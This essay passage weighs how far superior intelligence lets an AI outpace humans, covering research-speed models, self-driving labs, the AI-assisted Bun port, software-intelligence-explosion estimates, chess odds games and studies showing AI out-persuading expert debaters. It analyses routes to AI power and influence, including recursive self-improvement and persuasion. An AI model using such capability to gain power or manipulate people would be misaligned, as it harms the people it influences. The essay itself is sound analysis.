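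Slow progress can still beat a deadline. If a unit is one day, each physical test takes 100 days, and the superintelligent researcher finishes in 2.7 years while the ordinary one takes 24. With a five-year limit, only the superintelligent researcher would get the result in time. So the model supports the group claim, provided that the best human groups choose as badly as β = 0.1 implies.

### Where the ceiling comes from

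Nobody has measured β for people or for AI systems. The ceiling of 9 is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers. He also simulated two much weaker researchers, for whom the ceilings are 100 and 1,000.

The ceiling also depends on the weaker researcher sometimes recognising the best hypothesis. If β_low is zero, the weaker researcher succeeds only by luck, and the multiplier becomes

$$M = \frac{\beta_{\text{high}} + (1-\beta_{\text{high}})\,r}{r}$$

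With β_high = 0.9, this is 9.1 when one hypothesis in ten is productive, about 90 when one in a hundred is, and about 900,000 when one in a million is. It grows without limit as productive hypotheses become rarer. If the productive hypothesis isn't in the pool that people draw from, they never test it, and the unlimited-time claim is true. People who think a superintelligence would see what humans cannot are talking about this situation, so Luuk's bound doesn't answer them.

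The simulations limited how much a huge gap in intelligence could matter, because the pool in that setting contained only 1,000 hypotheses. Luuk's weakest researcher chose almost at random, with β = 0.0009, but could not waste more than 1,000 tests and needed about 800. The superintelligent researcher was at most 82 times faster, far below the ceiling of 1,000. Real pools can be far larger, such as the estimated 10³³ possible drug-like molecules that Luuk cites, and nobody could test all of those at random.

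The model overstates the smarter researcher's advantage in another way. A perfect chooser knows which untested hypothesis is best, which, as Luuk says, contradicts the premise that it lacks knowledge. If the available evidence doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, β is close to zero for everyone and the multiplier is close to 1, as with the hidden fingers. The advantage is largest when there is evidence that people have failed to use.

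### Better tests

Luuk lists several things his model leaves out, including races between rivals, the reuse of earlier results to build new ones, and discovery by reasoning alone. The model also treats every test as a fixed wait for a yes or no about one hypothesis, and this simplification may matter more here than the omissions he lists.

Luuk acknowledges that real experiments can be more informative than this, but expects the difference to be a constant factor that changes little. The clicking lock suggests otherwise. Each extra digit in the code multiplies the work by ten if the lock doesn't click, but eleven attempts are enough for a code of any length if it does. Luuk replies that a perfect chooser needs very few tests anyway, which is true only because a perfect chooser already knows the answer and is just confirming it. A real researcher has to learn from tests, and can learn much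 more from well-designed ones.

Researchers can also skip intermediate tests. The perfect chooser uses its 902 units on about nine discoveries, confirming each before starting the next. A researcher who was sure enough of the theory could build the finished product and test it once, which would take 100 units. Engineers do this with bridges, because they understand the forces involved. But if the researcher is 90% sure of each of the nine steps, the product has only a 39% chance of working. For a 95% chance, the researcher must be 99.4% sure of every step.

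Tests can also become shorter. Doctors once judged HIV drugs by how many patients fell ill or died. They now measure the amount of virus in the blood, and can tell within a year whether a drug works. Luuk points out that researchers must check any such shortcut against the slower test before trusting it, so the first use saves little time. Later uses can save a great deal, which Luuk admits his simulation does not capture.

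Running many tests at once is another way to save time. Luuk says that this produces more results but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them, and it doesn't help when each test depends on the last. It also takes more laboratories. If an AI gets a thousand laboratories and the human group gets one, the two are no longer being compared with the same resources.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

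In a *self-driving laboratory*, a program chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. Researchers can use these laboratories to measure how many experiments better choices save. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a review of such measurements, defines the *acceleration factor* as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the program needs.

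The reference method is often to pick experiments at random. In Luuk's terms, this compares the program with a researcher whose β is zero, and most chemists choose better than that. A large acceleration factor is therefore evidence that choosing well saves tests, but it doesn't show how much better the program is than an experienced person.

In *AutoSciLab* (2024), a program had to find the spacing of a sawtooth pattern that produced the strongest signal. Researchers already knew the answer. After 10 initial experiments, the program found it in about 5 more. With only one number to vary, a person plotting the results by hand might have done about as well. Choosing experiments well should matter more when there are dozens of quantities to vary, because nobody can then try more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

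These laboratories still have to wait for chemical reactions to finish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) judges that they come closest to a closed scientific loop, in which each result leads automatically to the next experiment. But it describes them as expensive and difficult to scale. Results are noisy, and the instruments, robots and safety rules limit what a program can try. Other laboratories then have to replicate the findings, which takes more time that the program can't shorten.

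### What else has to be in place

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or land. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that can limit the returns:

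- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and metals corrode at a certain rate.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits or a refusal to take part.
- The laws of physics forbid some things outright.

Amodei predicts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He does not expect it to transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. But he also does not think that a shortage of data or social obstacles would keep it from achieving much. He expects intelligence to find ways around most limits eventually, though not around physical laws.

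That forecast comes from someone who sells AI, and the five limits do not determine the predicted speedup. A reader could accept all five and expect biology to go twice as fast, or fifty times. The speedup depends on how far thinking can replace the things in short supply.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They begin with a standard economic model, in which technology at level *A* improves at the rate

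$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, E^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

where *E* is the total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work. The factor *A*⁻²·⁴ makes progress harder as technology advances, because people tend to find the easy ideas first.

Research effort now grows by about 4% a year, and in this model technology then improves by 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times faster, effort must immediately rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10, and then grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. After ten years, effort is about 620 times its original level. So a thousandfold increase gives more than a century of progress in a decade.

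This calculation leaves out experiments and equipment. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold. They expect AI to exceed this easily. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the effort of all human researchers.

How well this works depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. To justify the allowance, they combine thinking *C* with physical work and equipment *P* as

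$$E = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

Here 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. In this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If thinking increases 10,000-fold and nothing else changes, effort rises about 630-fold, and technology at first improves some 126 times faster. In the partial speed-up formula, by contrast, thinking can't replace waiting at all. If thinking takes 70% of the time and becomes 10,000 times faster, progress is only 3.3 times faster. (A share of spending is not the same as a share of time, but the difference between 126 and 3.3 is much too large for that to explain.)

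Real research probably falls in between. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable model, in which extra researchers do the work that can run in parallel but eventually have to wait for experiments that must follow one another. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth to about 20% a year, only a little more than they need for their argument. This estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that when they include it, "the case no longer seems clear".

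They have three main replies to the worry about experiments:

1. A century of progress on average does not require a century in every field. Mathematics and computer science could race ahead while medicine lagged.
2. With so much thinking available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing the best experiments and analysing the results.
3. People would build more laboratories, and robots would eventually run them.

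The reply about averages is sound, but it means we can't use the estimate to predict whether a particular outcome, such as a drug that a patient needs, will become available within ten years. The reply about design seems stronger, since much of the benefit of the clicking lock came from choosing which codes to enter. The reply about more laboratories relies on extra resources. So does part of the projected growth in effort, because even the cautious scenario includes a thousandfold increase in the computers that run AI. The estimate is therefore better evidence about how fast the world might change than about what an AI could do with the same resources as people.

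AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is their best example of thinking that replaces experiments. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and they estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined since the 1970s. It also leaves out details that matter for drugs, which experiments can reveal. Computation took over from experiments here once people had done enough of them, which suggests that fields with large collections of good data will benefit first.

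### How long a drug takes

Drug development has almost every kind of delay on Amodei's list. Luuk roughly estimates that making a candidate molecule takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and trials in people take years. Some side effects appear only after decades.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. An AI that could perfectly predict which drugs work would test only those, and could develop about ten drugs for what one costs today. It would reduce the wait for any one drug by much less than the cost, because companies already test many candidates at the same time, and the successful one would still have to go through trials. Testing whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years, unless researchers find a measurement that predicts the result earlier.

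Rules add further delays, though these are often short compared with the trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A likely reason is that they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. People could drop that rule in an emergency, but volunteers' immune systems would still take just as long to respond.

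### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment from the summer of 2025 that measured how much AI advice helps people with hands-on work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

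Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by two and a half.

The models may have helped modestly. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, they succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is a small example of advice reducing the number of tests, though the cells still grew at their usual speed.

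The models were much less useful for joining pieces of DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People who used them made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, possibly because watching someone do the work teaches things that are hard to put into words.

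By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

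The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They suggest that a system can have far more biological knowledge than its users and still help them little with laboratory work, at least when it can only advise beginners. The same advice might achieve more with an expert, or with a robot that carries it out exactly. The models in the laboratory experiment are also more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of this gap between knowledge and practical help remains.

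## Software and AI research, where ideas can be tested quickly

A programmer who changes a line of code can often find out within seconds whether the program still works, while a biologist growing cells in a dish has to wait days. Suppose each step of a project takes an hour of thought followed by one test, and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. The whole project goes about 265 times faster if each test takes ten seconds, but less than 1% faster if each test takes a week. A faster-thinking AI should therefore have its biggest advantage in software, and much of AI research consists of writing and running software.

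### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that he wanted to end recurring crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the mistakes that caused them. Sumner is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and developed the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

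The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on the rest. He then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically, one copy wrote or repaired code and two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

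At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the whole translation would have taken seven hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, and none of the code worked at that point, so most of the 11 days went on repairs. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and after Claude had fixed those, 972 test files still failed. Two days later only 23 were still failing, and on 14 May the program passed all its tests on all six types of machine.

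Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Nobody has tested this estimate, but it doesn't look like an exaggeration, because each engineer would have had to translate and debug some 700 lines every working day. To do those three person-years of work in 11 days, a company would need about 100 such engineers, even if the work divided perfectly. It is very unlikely that 100 people know Bun that well. If Sumner's estimate is roughly right, no organised group without AI could have done the port in 11 days, so the port supports the group claim.

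The port was also cheap, as the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work that it replaced. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, because they could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. In practice, the alternative was to keep the old program. But the port doesn't support the unlimited-time claim, since engineers already know how to translate programs and a team with enough time could have finished this one.

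The port went quickly partly because Bun already had an unusually good set of tests, with more than a million individual checks. The tests are written in a language that doesn't depend on Bun's own, so the same tests run on both the Zig and Rust versions, and Claude could compare its version with the old one as often as needed. Few projects start with a working example of exactly what they are supposed to produce.

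Even so, the tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all of which have been fixed. In one, an important instruction sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished versions of a program, so a feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for some of its users. But the new version seems to work well enough for wide use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun and appears to use the new version already, since Willison (2026), an outside programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it.

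### More code, but not as much more software

Most programmers also have to decide what to build and persuade colleagues to accept it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through three generations of AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code led developers to save 40% more changes. Adding conversational assistants brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of versions released to users by 30%.

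Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, enough of either can make up for any shortage of the other. At 0.25, if both kinds of effort matter equally at the start, even unlimited AI effort raises output by just 26% in the standard formula. Four app marketplaces show a similar pattern, with moderately more new apps but no rise in total app use. Few people may want some of the extra software.

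*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where work gets stuck in one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target after ten months.

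It is less certain how much of this came from AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools and the firm changed in other ways over the same months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of others at the firm whose use of AI had not changed. Their preferred estimate is an increase of 46%. Two stricter methods give increases of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% increase is not statistically significant. The gain was also much smaller in older code, where it could be due to chance.

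The engineers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

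The delay had moved from writing code to reading it, and the company responded by having people read less of it. Whether this was a mistake depends on how many faults got through. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that such measures miss faults that take longer to appear. Sumner also merged far more code than he could read, but he had a million checks to rely on. A company building a new feature has to write its tests first, and somebody has to judge whether they test the right thing.

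### Network security

Attacks on computer networks can also be quick to test. Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University, notes that the field is entirely digital, so AI developers can get training data from normal operations, from experiments or by having programs play against each other. Individual exchanges between attackers and defenders happen at network speed. But Lohn also reviews the proposition that cyber conflict is slower at the level of operations and strategy, where people decide what they want to achieve.

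The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI systems on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimates takes people 20 hours. A system that completes the attack has done something people can also do, though perhaps much faster. But a system that succeeds at each step 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors would complete all 32 steps in only 72% of attempts.

AI systems are getting better at long tasks in general. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software and research tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate doubles every 4.2 months. If that continues, systems that can now complete one-hour tasks at that rate of success will be followed in about 18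 months by systems that can complete 20-hour tasks.

As an example of what frontier systems can already do, Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Each flaw could let an ordinary user gain powers reserved for the administrator. People find flaws of this kind too, but they may not be able to find a thousand by a given date. Someone still has to check the repairs, and if the maintainers can check ten a week, they will need nearly two years.

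### Two ways to improve an automated researcher

When AI does AI research, its results can make the next round of research faster. A *software intelligence explosion* is progress that keeps accelerating in this way without more computers or human researchers. It is the most extreme case of Bostrom's indirect reach, because the system can do more and more with the same starting resources.

Tadepalli models AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. AI can improve in *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, or in *capability*, the share of tasks it can do at all. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, so in this model quantity can still replace quality within a task. But no number of AI copies can do a task that is beyond all of them, just as a crowd of students may not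 replace one outstanding researcher.

Let *L* be the amount of research labour that people supply and α the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI had unlimited computing power for its share, total research capacity would still be at most

$$\bar R(\alpha) = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2 to the power 2.56, or about 5.9 times what people could do alone. With 90% automated, it is about 367 times.

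The ceiling for half the tasks is higher than 2 for two reasons. People who no longer work on the automated half can move to the other half, which doubles the effort there, and abundant automated work partly makes up for the shortage of everything else. If automated work could not make up for that shortage at all (σ = 0), the ceilings would be 2 and 10. At the top of Tadepalli's range (σ = 0.83), they would be about 59 and 760,000. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of an acceleration, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

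The ceiling also assumes unlimited computing. With a fixed stock of computers, AI supplies a limited amount of labour, which Tadepalli measures in the equivalent number of human researchers. Total capacity can never exceed human labour plus AI labour, however many kinds of task the AI can do. At σ = 0.61, the model gives these multiples of what people could do alone:

| AI labour, compared with human labour | Half the tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
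|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

If AI labour only equals human labour, automating more than half of the tasks adds nothing, because the same computers have to cover more kinds of work. If AI can do only half the tasks, going from 100 times human labour to an unlimited amount adds very little, because people still have to finish the other half. Large gains require AI to become both more efficient and more capable.

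### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Because ideas get harder to find in AI research too, an explosion requires each doubling of past research effort to more than double what AI can contribute next. Tadepalli calculates one *return* for efficiency and another for capability:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here *g*ᵥ, *g*ᴿ and *g*ₕ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research staff and the time horizon. The number *s* is the share of the time horizon's growth that comes from better software rather than more computers, and *k* describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. In the model, the explosion happens only if both returns exceed 1.

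For the efficiency return, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by one of 0.86 (on a logarithmic scale) and gets 1.07, which is barely enough. The capability return is 3.45, a larger margin. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

That conversion is the weakest part of the capability estimate. It assumes AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, but a short task can be hard for AI for other reasons. METR's measure also counts AI as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, far below the 95% suggested earlier for an available action. Tadepalli replies that the choice of success rate changes the length of the time horizon but not how fast it grows, and the formula uses only the growth.

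Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how he chose the ranges.

The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that differ by a factor of ten or more. One of Tadepalli's sources counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models. Its figure would give an efficiency return of about 0.1 and no explosion. Genewein and colleagues regard a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models as conservative, and that gain would give a return of 1.3. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with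 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The model also leaves out the advantage that people who worry about superintelligence often have in mind, which is ability beyond any human's. Capability in the model covers only tasks that people can do. If an AI became far better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, Tadepalli would count this as more efficient work on an existing task. His results therefore describe a system that does ordinary research in enormous quantities, and a system with better judgment than any human researcher might progress faster.

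### The time and computers that experiments need

Some ideas in AI research take much longer to test. Testing a new way of training models usually requires training a model with it, which can occupy many computers for days or weeks. Tadepalli's model includes the computers that run automated researchers but not the ones that run their experiments. He acknowledges that a shortage of computers for experiments could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

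How big an obstacle depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*. According to Tadepalli, their estimates run from no substitution at all to easy substitution. That covers almost every possible answer. Suppose that thinking and experimental computing matter equally at first, and that only thinking increases. If the elasticity between them is 0.5, unlimited thinking can do no more than double the rate of research. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. (MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for research in general has an elasticity of exactly 1.)

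Experiments on small models might get around the shortage, since they are faster and use less computing power. But researchers who rely on them have to know that the results will hold for large models, and small experiments can miss improvements that depend on scale. Better judgment would help here, as in the laboratory, by reducing the number of large tests.

Even with plenty of computers, each round of improvement takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the *generation time*. In many models, including Tadepalli's, an explosion means that the level of technology reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, but such models still describe very abrupt growth. He argues that this kind of growth is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly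 towards zero.

If the first generation of AI systems takes a year to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would take two years in total. But if training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, the halving stops after the fourth generation, and the systems then improve once a month. The improvements may still be very large, and may even grow from one month to the next, but only a finite number of generations can be completed by any given date.

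Ord also found kinds of growth that many economic models cannot represent. In these models, the speed of progress is usually proportional to a power of the current level *A*. If the power is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is even slightly higher, the level becomes infinite in finite time. If the speed is *A* log *A*, growth is faster than any exponential but the level never becomes infinite. So the dramatic endpoint in Tadepalli's model comes partly from a mathematically convenient assumption, although rapid acceleration would matter a great deal even without that endpoint.

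### Measured speed-ups in AI research

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much their own research has changed. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) divides Anthropic's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, as Tadepalli describes, and weights them by the staff time they take. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

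The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to take on half the work. Tadepalli's formula gives a higher ceiling for 26%, about 2.2 times, because it allows people to move to the remaining tasks. AI may also speed up tasks that it does not lead, which neither calculation includes. It seems safe to conclude that AI is doing much more of Anthropic's research than it did in February, but not that the research is going twice as fast.

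Independent measurements of programmers don't clearly show a sustained doubling either. The company that He and colleagues studied did double its pull requests, but their preferred estimate of AI's effect is well below that, and pull requests are not research results. In one of the few experiments on experienced developers, METR found in the first half of 2025 that those who used AI took about 20% longer to finish tasks in open-source projects. The tools have improved so much since then that this result is now dated.

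METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part, as they did not want to work without AI for some of the tasks. Those who did take part probably gained less from AI than those who declined, so the experiment likely underestimates the speed-up. Researchers may soon have trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI for such comparisons.

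## How far skill makes up for fewer resources

Nobody was trying to stop Claude from translating Bun. A plan that would work unopposed may fail once someone with more money, people or weapons works against it. One way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome is to look at chess games played *at odds*, where the stronger player starts without one of their pieces.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

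Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program. Volunteers have adapted versions of it to play with a piece missing, and by December 2025 these had played more than a million games on the website Lichess.

Chess ratings make the results comparable. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player can expect to score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

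A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and it takes a lead of about 510 to reach 95%. The formula also works backwards, so any score corresponds to a rating gap:

| Program gives up | Time for each human player | Opponents | Program's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | 3.5 of 8 | −44 |
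| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Three of the world's top 50 | 32.5 of 38 | +309 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 22 of 31 | +155 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 44.5 of 59 | +195 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 for such games on Lichess | 363 of 446 | +256 |
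| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | 14 of 34 | −62 |

A positive gap means the program, despite its missing piece, played like someone rated that much higher than its opponents. The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and Xiong's from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The rest come from two forum discussions, *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported most of these scores. He isn't neutral, but the games are public.

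The chess program usually takes only a second or two per move, even when its opponent has an hour. Playing without one of its rooks, it performed like a player rated about 2909 in three-minute games and 2321 in 90-minute games. The extra thinking time was therefore worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans.

To express a piece's value in rating points, we need to know the rating of the opponents a chess program breaks even with when it gives up that piece. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in long games, its program plays at about 2600 without a knight and 2400 without a rook, so giving up a rook lowers its rating by about 200 points more than giving up a knight. The full drop from giving up a knight depends on how strong the program would be with all its pieces, which nobody has measured on the human scale. If its rating would be 3500, a knight is worth 900 points. A player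 rated 2600 could then expect to score about one point in 180 games with equal pieces, and half the points with an extra knight.

On the same assumption, an extra rook is worth 1,100 points in long games but only about 600 in three-minute games, where players have little time to work out how to use it.

Better play can also turn a losing score into a winning one at the same handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won 7–3 against an early version that started without a knight. That December, a version trained specially for odds games won 9.5–4.5 against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. By the formula, the program had gained about 280 rating points in nine months, though two short matches give only a rough estimate.

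The program avoids even exchanges of pieces because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. It also keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. In the Jerusalem games, nobody beat the program when it played without a rook unless another program rated their moves at least 97% accurate, and some people lost with over 90%.

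Most of these scores fall short of the 95% standard of reliability suggested earlier. But Blass found that Mario Villanueva, an international master (the title below grandmaster), had lost 169 of his last 177 games against the program when it started without a knight, or just over 95%. Beating him in fast games with that handicap therefore seems to be an available action for the program. It is hard to imagine any human player, or any committee of players without computers, doing the same.

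Opponents who only want to avoid losing have an easier task. Pablo Restrepo, who took part in the discussion with Kaufman, played 14 games in which the program started without a rook. He drew five and lost nine. In two of the draws, he closed the position with his pawns and spent most of the game moving his king back and forth between two squares. A government that only wants to keep things as they are would be satisfied with the equivalent of such a draw.

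### What the game leaves out

Both chess players can see every piece, but in war or business each side hides things from the other. Suppose that half of all contests are decided by something neither side could have known, and that the better side wins all the rest. It then wins 75% of the time, which equals a lead of about 190 chess rating points. More skill can't raise that figure. However, the better side might work out some of what its opponent is hiding.

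A game's rules also determine which moves are possible. Outside the game, a player can bribe the opponent or tamper with the cameras, as in Yudkowsky's examples, and a more inventive player will probably find more such options.

In chess, a player who is a rook down can't borrow one or bring in an ally, and can gain a piece only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. In most real conflicts, the side with fewer resources can look for lenders and allies. But third parties can also join its opponent, and may be more likely to do so if its skill frightens them.

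Finally, the chess program has practised one game an enormous number of times, with a clear result each time. Nobody can practise a particular war or election thousands of times under real conditions. The odds games show that skill can outweigh a large material disadvantage, but we can't use them to calculate how many soldiers or dollars skill could make up for.

### Persuading people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give a misleading picture of what AI could do elsewhere. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that a more capable system does not automatically have more of it. They also think that people are already close to the best possible performance in many important tasks, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. They predicted that AI would not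 meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Part of their argument depends on whom AI is compared with. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The claim that AI is more intelligent than a group of people is false by definition if the group can hand its work to the same AI, but then we learn nothing about how well people would do against an AI that works for someone else.

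Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The table gives the average shift, compared with participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics:

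| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

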